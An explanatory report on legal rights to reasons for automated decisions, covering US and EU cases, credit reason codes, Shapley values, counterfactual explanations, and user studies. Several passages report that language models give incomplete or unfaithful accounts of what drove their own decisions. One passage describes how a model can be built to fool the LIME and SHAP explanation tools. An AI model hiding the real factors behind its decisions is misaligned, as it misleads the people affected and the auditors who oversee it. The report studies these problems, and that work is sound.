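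The district had told teachers that it could not correct a single score because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's score. In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Judge Stephen Smith concluded that no teacher could verify her own score without the data behind all the others. He compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed over a urine test after a laboratory destroyed the samples. A description of the laboratory's methods was not enough for the controllers because they needed to test the samples.

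Smith let the teachers' claim about procedure go forward. He dismissed their claim that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The district could therefore use a crude measure to judge teachers, but it probably could not dismiss them over scores that nobody outside the company could check. The district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

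### European law after two credit scores

European courts met a similar problem in consumer credit. A lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, reported a poor score for her. The agency told her the score and outlined its general method but kept the factors and weights secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. But the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice closed this gap by treating such a score as the decision, which puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score works. Mondaq notes that the judgment did not settle how much that company must explain.

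The Court of Justice of the European Union took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her as uncreditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, so it had apparently shown her a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

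An expert advising the Vienna court thought that CK needed the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. He also thought she needed a year's worth of scores from the same calculation to check the agency's account. The Court of Justice instead held that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, concise and clear enough for them to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor an account of every step satisfies this. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far different data would have changed the outcome, might be enough. It also required the agency to explain why its real assessment differed from the score it had disclosed.

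The right to an explanation comes under Article 15 of the GDPR, so people have to ask for one, and getting it can take a long time. An Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what she should receive.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an official makes with a system's help. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer of a high-risk system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article sets no deadline, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, Article 86 will probably have little practical effect before then. Its wording also allows a poor answer. In Ms Dunne's case, the deployer could give the two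 wage entries as the main elements, or only the words "income above the limit".

### Reason codes in American lending

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender must give the applicant its principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot simply write that she failed its internal standards or fell short of the qualifying score. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary published by the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repayment. For example, the lender must tell her if the age of her car was a principal reason for the refusal.

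The commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted. The lender can list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant can therefore get an accurate list of reasons and still have to guess what the lender held against her.

CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* offers lenders a sample form with a checklist of common reasons and a space for any others. One box reads "unable to verify income", which means the same as Ms Dunne's code R14. A checklist suits lenders who all consider similar factors, but a complex model may use data that the list's drafters didn't anticipate, and the lender may then be tempted to tick the closest box.

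In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that lenders owe specific reasons even if their models are too complex for them to understand. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed the use of the checklist. If a model refused someone because of her profession, the lender would probably break the rule by ticking "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", even if the lender regarded profession as a guide to future income. A lender that cut a customer's credit because of where he shopped would probably have to identify the type of shop, because "purchasing history" would be too vague.

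CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons still applies, since the circulars only interpreted it, and the commentary on the sample forms already warns lenders against ticking the closest factor on the form. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, has published advice on how to use the circulars, and the other guidance withdrawn that day, in court (NCLC, 2025). The withdrawal gives lenders little new legal freedom, but borrowers must now persuade a judge without the regulator's support.

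Amendments to Regulation B that took effect on 21 July 2026 kept the requirement that lenders give reasons but removed one way to use those reasons. According to NCLC, the regulator now interprets the Act as not covering practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. A woman who learns that her profession counted against her can still correct the lender if it recorded the wrong one, but on the regulator's reading she cannot use the Act to complain that the factor mostly excludes women.

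### What platforms owe their users

The EU's Digital Services Act requires more of online platforms than Regulation B does of banks. When a platform removes a post, makes it harder to find, stops a user's payments or closes an account because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms, Article 17 requires it to give the user a statement of reasons by the day the restriction starts. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, any use it made of automated tools, the rule it applied and why the content broke that rule. It must also explain how to contest the decision and be precise enough for the user to do so effectively.

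A European whose photograph is removed from a social network has a stronger formal right to reasons than an American whose bank refuses her a mortgage. But platforms use templates to issue their statements of reasons in enormous numbers, and a template can cite the right rule without identifying the part of a post that broke it.

### Four tests

These cases and statutes support four tests for a statement of reasons: it should be specific to the case, accurate about what drove the result, usable for a challenge and given in time. A statement can pass one test and fail another. Idaho's spreadsheet was specific to K.S., but she could not use it to challenge the result. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" was easy to understand but apparently untrue. CK may eventually get an excellent explanation, but it will come too late for the phone contract it concerns.

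| Rule | Specific | True | Usable | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American due process, in Idaho and Houston | What changed for this person | Enough access to check the result | Enough detail to prepare a defence or show an error | Before the authority confirms the loss |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Which of her data the company used | Procedure and principles actually applied | Must let her contest the decision | After a request, usually within a month |
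| AI Act, Article 86 | Main elements of the decision | The system's role | Clear and meaningful | After a request, no deadline |
| Regulation B | Principal reasons | Factors actually considered or scored | No duty to explain how a factor counted | Within 30 days of a complete application, or after a request |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Facts and the rule the content broke | Facts relied on and use of automation | Must allow an effective complaint | By the day the restriction starts |

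A reader can usually tell from the letter whether a reason is specific, usable and on time, but usually not whether it is true. CK had grounds to doubt the agency's account only because it contradicted the outcome. A plausible list of weaknesses would have given her no reason to doubt it. Someone with access to the system, such as a court's expert, a regulator or the agency's own staff, has to check whether the reasons are true.

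### The tests on one refusal

Suppose that Ms Dunne's agency, having read some of this law, replaces its bare reason code with a fuller letter:

> We refused your application for Rent Support on April 14. Our automated system compared your form with other records. The main factors were an income discrepancy, a recent change of employer and the size of your household. We would have approved your application if your monthly income had been $720 lower. You have 30 days from the date of this letter to ask for reconsideration. If you would like to see the records we used, please write to us and we will reply within 30 days.

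The letter is more specific than "R14 (income verification)" because it includes a figure particular to her case, $720. If she looked up the $1,900 limit and added the two, she would get $2,620, exactly twice her wage. But few people would think to do that, and the agency could have printed the total.

Its truth is harder to judge. The three factors may well be what raised her score. But the programme's rules allow the agency to refuse her for income above the limit, not for a change of employer, and her employer had not changed, only the payroll office. A lender may choose its own factors, so an accurate list of them can serve as its reasons, but an agency has to apply the law. Under the *Chenery* rule, it would also have to defend the refusal in court on the grounds it gave. Its letter should therefore state the legal ground and the facts behind it, and describe the software's part separately.

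The letter gives Ms Dunne almost no basis for a challenge. The sentence about $720 relies on the agency's income figure being correct and describes what would happen if she earned less. She actually earns $1,310, which is $590 under the limit, but the letter gives her no reason to suspect that the agency has a different figure. A counterfactual explanation suits someone who wants to know what to change and whose data are right, but it can mislead someone whose data are wrong.

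Also, if she writes for the records on the day the letter arrives and the agency takes its full 30 days, she will see the duplicate wage after her time to object has run out. American loan applicants can also wait a long time for reasons. CFPB's *Sample Form C-5* (2022) gives an applicant 60 days to ask for reasons and the lender another 30 to supply them. The lender also has 30 days to make its decision, so an applicant might learn the reasons four months after completing her application.

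### Secrecy and gaming

Developers object that full reasons would give away trade secrets. In Idaho, part of each person's budget depended on a commercial questionnaire of about 20 pages. Assessors copied points from it by hand onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Recipients could look at particular questions and answers but could not copy them or use the questionnaire at a hearing, because its publisher feared losing money. Judge Winmill held that nobody could prove a scoring error under those restrictions. He ordered the state to make a plan for letting people see the parts they needed and use them at a hearing, and suggested a protective order to prevent wider disclosure.

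In Houston, Smith wrote that the teachers had no right to SAS's code, but that a public body such as the school district should lose a policy that relies on a secret algorithm incompatible with due process. In CK's case, the Court of Justice held that the company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

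Of these answers, Idaho's helps the individual most, because she can look for the mistake herself. The European answer depends on an official who does not know her life and may not notice a factual error about it. But it is better suited to checking whether a company's explanation matches its model, which CK could not have done alone.

Some courts have tolerated more secrecy. Smith cited *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed a computerised risk score at sentencing because the score did not determine the sentence. Any authority can describe its score as one factor among several, as Houston did. But Smith did not believe hearing officers could freely disregard the score, because the district had an official goal of removing 85% of the teachers who scored badly.

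The fact a person needs is often separate from what the developer keeps secret. Ms Dunne, for example, needs two lines from a payroll database, and the model's developer has no claim to either. The teachers' case was different because SAS's program was secret, and the way it worked meant they could not check their scores without it.

The other common objection is that people who know the reasons will game the system. The Idaho publisher warned of "teaching to the test", meaning that people would learn which answers led to more care. Winmill took the concern seriously but gave more weight to the risk of wrongly cutting someone's care. The assessments were annual, so a recipient could in principle use what she learned from one in the next. But the assessor also used observation and medical records, which are harder to game than interview answers.

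American lenders have disclosed scoring factors to refused applicants for about fifty years and still rely on scores. An applicant who learns that her debts counted against her and pays them off has become a better risk. Gaming is a danger when people can change a factor without changing what it is supposed to measure, and a lender with such a factor may do better to drop it than to hide it. The EU's Digital Services Act makes a narrow exception for the clearest abuse, so platforms need not give reasons to people who post deceptive commercial content in bulk, because they would use the reasons to get the next batch through.

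## How reasons are calculated from a model's output

When a lender refuses someone because of a score, it has to turn that score into a few short reasons. American lenders did this with points scorecards long before they used machine learning. The newer methods still compare the applicant with someone else, and the lender's choice of comparison can change which reason comes first.

### From points to phrases

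Mr Hale, an invented applicant, wants a car loan. The lender's scorecard awards points for four factors, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 130. Mr Hale gets 110, so he is rejected. To find the reasons for the rejection, the lender's software subtracts his points on each factor from a reference value, ranks the differences and prints the phrases attached to the largest ones.

| Factor | His record | His points | Maximum | Shortfall from maximum | Average applicant | Shortfall from average |
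|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest open account | 4 years | 30 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Share of card limits in use | 85% | 15 | 50 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Late payments | One, last year | 45 | 60 | 15 | 50 | 5 |
| Time in current job | 3 years | 20 | 30 | 10 | 18 | −2 |
| Total | | 110 | 220 | 110 | 148 | 38 |

If the applicant's score on each factor is compared with the maximum, his main problem is the age of his oldest account, and he might conclude that he can only wait. Comparing his scores with the average applicant's instead makes his card balances the main problem, and he could start paying those off this month.

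When Mr Hale's points are compared with the maximum, the account comes first because it carries the most points and hardly anyone earns all 80. The average applicant misses 40 of them too. Mr Hale's job also counts against him in this comparison, although he scores better on it than the average applicant.

The CFPB's commentary on Regulation B accepts two methods: a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. A lender that used the maximum could argue that its results are similar enough because the same two factors head both of Mr Hale's lists, but he will probably act on whichever comes first. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and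 Raghavan, 2019) says it is unclear whether lenders use either of the regulator's methods.

### Shapley values

Subtraction works on a scorecard because the points for each factor don't depend on the other factors. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose the lender adopts a model that scores the four factors as before but subtracts another 12 points when someone has both nearly full cards and a recent late payment. Mr Hale's score drops to 98. Neither factor alone would have triggered the 12-point deduction, so the lender needs a rule for dividing it between them.

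Shapley values, which come from game theory, are one way to divide the lost points between the factors. The calculation starts with a reference applicant who earns the average 148 points and has neither problem. It replaces that person's values with Mr Hale's, one factor at a time, and records how far each replacement lowers the score. If his card balances are entered first, they lower it by 25 points and the late payment lowers it by 17, its original 5 plus the 12 lost only when both problems are present. If the late payment is entered first, it lowers the score by 5 and the card balances lower it by 37.

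The four factors can be entered in 24 orders, and the card balances come before the late payment in half of them. Averaged over all 24 orders, the card balances lower his score by 31 points and the late payment lowers it by 11. The age of his account still lowers it by 10, and his job still raises it by 2. Together, these effects account for the 50-point gap between him and the reference applicant. The late payment is now his second reason, ahead of the age of his account.

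Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the standard formula, which in slightly different notation is:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* factors, and *v*(*S*) is the number of points lost when the factors in *S* have Mr Hale's values and the rest keep the reference applicant's. The term in square brackets is the extra loss from adding factor *j*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *j*. On the original scorecard, each factor adds the same loss in every order, so the Shapley values are the shortfalls in the table's last column.

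Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a general tool, SHAP, on this idea. It gives each factor an importance value for a particular prediction. SHAP usually compares a person with a set of background records. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) instead applies a variant with a single reference record to refused loans, as in Mr Hale's case.

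The choice of reference matters as much here as it did on the scorecard. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of his available credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had just passed, his delinquency was the largest factor. With the same record and model, his credit use became the largest factor when they compared him with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like his, and who used 27% of their credit on average.

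If a file records the same late payment in two fields that count equally, the method splits the payment's effect between them, and each half may rank too low to appear in the letter. Sudjianto and Burakov deal with this by grouping related fields. They treat a card's balance, its limit and the share of the limit in use as one block, because changing any one of them changes at least one of the others.

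A factor's effect on an applicant's score can differ from how much it helps the lender predict default. Once a lender knows that someone has missed payments, high card balances may add little to the prediction, even if the model takes off many points for them. A Shapley value can therefore correctly describe a factor's effect on the score without showing that the effect was justified.

### Counterfactual explanations

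In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations as a useful way for a company to explain a decision without revealing how its model works. These explanations tell people what would have changed the decision. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000 and that it would have lent to him at £45,000.

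Mr Hale needs 20 more points on the original scorecard. If using 40% of his card limits would earn 35 points instead of 15, he could pass by paying off part of his balances. If a nine-year-old account would earn 50 points instead of 30, he would also have passed if his account were five years older. A perfect payment record would add only 15 points and the longest time in a job only 10, so neither would be enough alone, but both together would.

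All of these are true counterfactuals. To pick one, Wachter and colleagues search for the altered record *x′* that is closest to the real record *x* and still gets the desired score *y′*:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

In the formula, *f* is the model. The squared term grows as the altered record's score gets further from the target, and raising *λ* increases the penalty for missing the target until the search finds a record that scores close enough. The distance *d* keeps the changes small. Years and percentages are not comparable, so the formula divides each change by that factor's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance between an applicant's value and the middle value.

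Suppose the MAD is 20 percentage points for card use and four years for account age. Cutting card use from 85% to 40% is a distance of 45 ÷ 20 = 2.25, and adding five years to the account's age is a distance of 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. The search returns the shorter distance, account age, so Mr Hale learns that he would have got the loan if he had opened the account five years earlier. At a lender whose customers' accounts are closer in age, with a MAD of two years, the same five years would be a distance of 2.5, and the search would return card use instead. As Barocas and colleagues point out, a scale based only on the spread of the data is somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view, because it ignores how hard each change would be for him.

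Wachter and colleagues reported similar effects in tests on a small neural network they trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a simpler distance measure, the search produced a counterfactual in which one student had an earlier grade average of 8.4, roughly twice the usual maximum. With the measure above, it changed only that student's exam score, from 18.3 to 34.9. They recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, since the closest may not be the most helpful. But *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes several types of counterfactual and finds that nearly all existing tools produce only one family of them.

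### Changes people cannot make

For two of the Black students in that test, the closest counterfactual combined a higher exam score with being white. This is useless as advice, but it is good evidence that race affected the model's output. A tool that left out changes that nobody can make would hide that evidence. If a counterfactual does not mention race, that proves little about whether race affected the decision, because each counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

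Even a change that the applicant can make may not have the effect the explanation implies. Barocas and colleagues give the example of someone who needs a higher income to get a loan. If he finds a better-paid job, his time with his current employer drops to zero, and he may be refused again. If he waits for a raise instead, his income and his time with his employer both increase, and he may need less extra income than the lender told him. Similarly, if Mr Hale pays off his oldest card and closes it, his oldest open account will be a newer one, so he will lose points. A letter that mentions only his balances gives him no reason to keep the card open.

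In some models, a change also raises an applicant's score only up to a point. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that gives higher scores to people who have been in their job for two to four years and lower scores after five. An applicant whose letter lists "length of employment" could not tell whether his had been too short or too long. The model may also change while he is following the advice, because lenders retrain their models regularly. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a person who makes the change gets the loan. Applicants could then rely on the advice, but the lender would have to honour an old model's decision after learning that it was a poor one.

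### Who chooses the explanation

A company that may choose among true explanations can pick the one that serves its interests. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that truthfully tells an applicant she can qualify for a loan by earning more, but doesn't mention that doing so leads to a high interest rate. She might have qualified for a cheaper loan by paying off debt instead, but she would not know to ask.

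*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest company can build a model that decides by race or gender alone and still get harmless-looking explanations from two widely used tools. One of them, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one person's record. Later work such as *SHLIME* (2025) proposes defences, but a regulator should not clear a model of discrimination just because its explanation displays never mention race. Comparing the outcomes of many real decisions is a better test. Wachter and colleagues favour explaining individual decisions, but they also think large-scale statistics are probably the best way to find systematic bias.

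### Recourse and contestation

Mr Hale's counterfactual assumes that the lender was right about him. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call this kind of help recourse. The person accepts the decision as correct and learns how to change his circumstances so that the next one is in his favour. In contestation, the decision may be wrong, and the person needs evidence to overturn it. Researchers have written far more about recourse than about contestation, even though scholars often justify explanations as a way to help people contest decisions.

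Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanation tools provide weak evidence for contesting a decision. They trained a model on German credit records and found an applicant who was refused a loan of 1,344 but would have been approved for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower, so something is wrong with the model. But the applicant may have been a bad risk at both amounts, and the model's mistake would then be approving the larger loan. They prove that even when a person's common sense is right, a counterfactual explanation that conflicts with it shows only that the model makes a mistake about somebody similar. A conflict with a LIME explanation can show even less, only that some nearby estimate is inaccurate. Since most models make some mistakes, a lender could admit that the model made one and still refuse the loan.

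They propose three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal by the decision-maker's own standards.

- **Wrong data.** The person shows that a recorded fact is false and that the model would have decided differently with the true one.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and other choices would have given models that perform as well overall but judge this person differently.
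- **Evidence the model never considered.** A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce earlier drafts and handwritten notes.

To use these, people would need to see their own data, try a limited number of other values in the model, learn how much equally good models disagree about their case, and submit further evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues write that the GDPR arguably gives Europeans rights to much of this already. They acknowledge that providing it could be expensive and might expose company secrets, but argue that a right to contest a decision means little without it, and that a company that cannot provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

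Evidence that the data was wrong makes the strongest case. A lender or agency that rejected it would have to argue that its own model gives bad answers when it has good data. Disagreement between models is weaker evidence. If 30 of 100 equally good models would approve someone, then by the paper's theorem the chance that a model from that set is wrong about her is at least 30%. But this minimum is based on the smaller of the two groups of models, so it can never exceed 50%, and disagreement alone cannot show that a refusal was more likely wrong than right. Disagreement seems a better reason for human review than for automatic reversal. It also matters little where a legal limit settles the question, as in Ms Dunne's case, because her income is the same whichever model is used.

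The sentence about $720 in her third letter gives her recourse. A counterfactual could also have helped her contest the refusal if it had followed the full form that Wachter and colleagues proposed, which begins with the value the company used. "We refused you because your monthly income was $2,620" would have shown her the error before she reached the advice. Wachter and colleagues suggested that counterfactuals could guide people in checking their data for mistakes.

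### Reasons written by language models

Scorecards and Shapley values produce numbers that somebody still has to put into words. Language models can directly write fluent explanations of other software's decisions or their own.

When rules determine a decision, researchers can check the explanation against those rules. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals by seven rule systems, including American rules on food assistance, student aid and public housing. In one case, a family had more than $100,000 in assets and owned a suitable home, either of which ruled out public housing. A model correctly explained that the family's assets were too high. A family that acted on this explanation would reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again because of the home.

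Arunkumar V counted an explanation as useful if some change to the facts it cited would reverse the decision. When a request was refused under several rules, five commercial models from leading companies met this standard in 92% to 99% of cases, and eleven small open models did so in 23% to 70%. All the models did worse as the number of independent reasons for refusal grew, and the commercial models averaged 84% when there were four or more. The cases were artificial combinations of facts, so the rates do not describe real applicants.

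The standard was also generous, because an explanation could meet it without telling the person which change to make. Arunkumar V therefore asked thirteen of the models, mostly small ones, to write to the applicant, then reran the request with exactly the changes they proposed. The advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model.

An agency that checks refusal letters only for accuracy will miss explanations that are accurate but useless to the applicant. Three language models acting as judges rated between 84% and 89% of the explanations highly for correctness, and those ratings barely separated useful explanations from useless ones. The best judge separated them almost perfectly when asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved. Telling the models that wrote the explanations to name every rule behind the refusal helped nearly all of those that had room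 to improve. Giving them a complete list of the reasons, calculated from the rules, worked even better for the three models tested.

That remedy depends on the model having access to the rules. One of the better open models gave useful explanations in 97% of cases when it could read the rules and 58% when it could not. For public housing, the rate fell from 100% to 15%. A company that adds a language model to a system it cannot inspect may get letters that read just as well but are much less reliable.

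A language model that makes the decision itself may have no list of rules to follow, and it can explain its answer inaccurately. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. In the paper's example, a model compares a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and gives the woman a 74% chance of being better qualified. The explanation would be incomplete if it mentioned only their personalities when their age or sex had also affected the figure, and neither candidate could tell from reading it. Arunkumar V's review of studies published between 2023 and 2026 reports that such omissions are common. It also covers 2025 research in which models often failed to identify a change that would have altered their own answer, although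 larger models do better.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) tested stated reasons by adding the information the model had said was missing. The candidates were possible answers to quiz questions, each with a short profile. If the model said it rejected a film because the profile did not mention the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence about the death and asked again. The control was an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

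In one of three designs, adding the missing fact changed the model's choice clearly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the other two designs did not confirm this. The most robust result was that an irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile the model had criticised than in one it had not mentioned, so some of the switching was unrelated to the stated reason. In about 32% of specific rejections, the fact the model called missing was already in the profile. Rastogi used small open models on trivia, so the figures are weak evidence about a large model that screens job applicants, but the method would suit such a model.

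Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from tests like these. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that the explanations reflect introspection, because a model produces them by the same process as its answers and has no separate access to how it reached a prediction. It also argues that existing tests do not suit such explanations, partly because a change as trivial as deleting a comma can alter a model's output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable, and found that the explanations helped readers predict how a model would assess altered cases. In one task, a reader studies a model's assessment of whether an employee will leave the company, then predicts its assessment after the employee's details are changed.

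These findings are compatible because an explanation can describe a model's general behavior well enough to help predict its next answer and still omit what decided a particular case. The general description may be enough for a company trying to understand its system, but a rejected applicant needs the reason in her own case. So far, nobody can guarantee that a language model's explanation of its own decision includes that reason.

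An employer can at least check a model's stated reasons against the record. In an audit of hiring software, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compares the stated reasons with the applicant's résumé, without claiming to show what happened inside the model. If a model writes that an applicant has no payroll experience but her résumé lists three years of it, she has grounds to challenge the decision, whatever caused it. The check would not reveal that her age had counted against her, because the model could give only true reasons and leave out her age.

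### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should stop explaining opaque models and use ones that people can understand directly. Slack and colleagues summarise her argument that an explanation added afterwards may not be faithful to the model and may show only correlations instead of the original computation. With a short scorecard or a few yes-or-no rules, the lender can print the actual calculation. Mr Hale could have received all four rows of his points and worked out where to find 20 more, without anyone having to choose a reference applicant for him.

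A lender should try a simple, readable model before assuming that it needs a complicated one, despite the usual objection that readable models predict less well. Freiesleben and colleagues trained two decision trees on the German credit data, one with at most three questions in a row and the other with up to sixteen. The short tree classified 73% of applicants correctly and the long one 68%. This is weak evidence for simplicity in general, because they left the long tree unrestricted to illustrate a model that fits its training data too closely. The dataset is also hard to predict, and a lender who approved everybody would be right 70% of the time.

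Readable models can still be wrong or unfair. The short tree refused one applicant because of the state of his bank account and because his loan would run for more than 31 months, although the records list him as a good borrower. He could read both rules but would still need other evidence to overturn the refusal. Innocent-looking factors can also stand in for race or sex, so bias can be hard to find even in a fully open model. Wachter and colleagues cite a study in which developers mainly used factors that people considered fair, and the resulting models were less accurate and slightly more racially biased.

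A readable model also helps only the people who can see it. Robodebt used a single division that any of its targets could have checked on a calculator, but the letters left it out. A simpler model would not have prevented Ms Dunne from being refused either, because an income limit alone would have excluded her based on a monthly income of $2,620.

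## What studies show about explanations given to affected people

Researchers have run many experiments on how to explain an automated decision to the person it affects. Most measured what people thought of the decision after reading an explanation. Hardly any tested whether the explanation helped someone find a mistake, which is what Ms Dunne needs it to do.

An explanation can affect five separate outcomes, and studies often treat evidence about one as evidence about another. Ms Dunne understands why the agency refused her if she knows that it put her income at $2,620. Perceived fairness is whether she thinks the agency treated her properly, and trust is whether she would rely on its system. Willingness to contest is whether she would send a payslip to dispute the income figure. Her challenge succeeds if the agency then corrects its decision.

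When the decision is wrong, these outcomes can conflict. A courteous letter about an "income discrepancy" might convince Ms Dunne that the system had checked her claim carefully. She would then trust it more, see the refusal as fairer, and have less reason to look for her payslips. If a study collected only her ratings, the letter would look like an improvement. Ratings are also a weak measure of understanding, because people can feel they understand something when they do not.

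### Four ways to explain a refusal

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles of explanation. The first lists the factors and how strongly each counted for or against the person. The second gives the change in each factor that would have reversed the decision, much like a counterfactual explanation. The third, case-based style describes the most similar person in the system's past data. The fourth, demographic style gives statistics for people of the same age, sex or occupation.

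Participants read about invented people such as Sarah, a 35-year-old driver whose insurer denies her its lowest price. In the case-based version, the insurer tells her about Claire, a customer with a similar record who had an accident within the year. Participants then rated whether they understood the process, whether the factors were appropriate, whether it was fair, and whether Sarah deserved the result.

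In the larger online experiment, 325 people each read twelve cases, always with the same style of explanation or with none. The style made little difference, affecting only how appropriate people found the factors and, for loans only and by a narrow margin, how fair they found the process. In a second experiment, 65 people saw four lenders or insurers turn down the same person, each with a different style of explanation. Here the style clearly mattered. Case-based explanations did worst, most consistently when compared with explanations that gave the changes needed for a different decision.

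Interviews with 19 people suggest why. One participant objected that a past employee's poor performance did not mean the next one would fail, since other things could have influenced it. Another complained that a demographic statistic gave the person nothing to act on.

A refused applicant usually gets one letter, so her position is closer to that of participants in the first experiment. A design team that compares four mock-ups side by side is more like the participants in the second, and it will probably overestimate how much its choice matters to someone who sees only one.

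The ratings also show that understanding and fairness are different outcomes. Ratings of whether the result was deserved correlated fairly closely with ratings of whether the process was fair (0.69), but much less with ratings of understanding (0.36).

### Explanation, human oversight and a right to object

Real decisions combine an explanation with other safeguards, and Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested several together. Their 267 participants read that a bank had refused a loan to an invented applicant called Kim. The researchers wrote 24 versions of the story, varying four things:

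- whether the bank explained the refusal;
- whether an employee checked decisions about which the software was unsure;
- whether Kim could object and add information, could ask a different person for a new decision, or could do neither;
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

Everyone saw the list of data the bank asked for, such as income and credit score. The explanation added the weight of each item and some changes that would have led to approval.

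Explanations improved people's ratings of the information Kim received and accounted for about 22% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. A right to object improved their ratings of the procedure and accounted for 14% of the corresponding variation. Human oversight had no detectable effect on the procedure ratings, and a further analysis favoured "no effect" by about seven to one. The procedure ratings predicted how fair people found the whole process more strongly than the information ratings did (coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27). A bank that improves its explanations but offers no way to object may therefore gain little in overall perceived fairness.

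People thought Kim had little say in the process, even when Kim could object. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice at −1.84 with no way to object, −0.81 with a chance to object and add information, and −0.65 with a new decision by another person. Their ratings of Kim's influence on the outcome also stayed below zero. These figures come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, so they are less certain than the main results.

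The finding on oversight should worry organisations that reassure people with a line such as "an officer reviewed this decision", because who that officer is may matter more than the fact of a review. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 223 people on how they see the human decision-maker in such a process. The decision-maker's profile affected their views, but the type of model and the source of its data did not.

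### Explanations with no content

An explanation can earn trust without containing any information. In an older psychology experiment, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had a small job, they agreed 60% of the time if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said only that she had to make copies, which told them nothing new.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in software. They asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants got no explanations. Ten got empty ones, such as a statement that the algorithm needed their details because those details were necessary for the algorithm. The other ten read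 about calorie needs and how certain the system was.

| Out of ten people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

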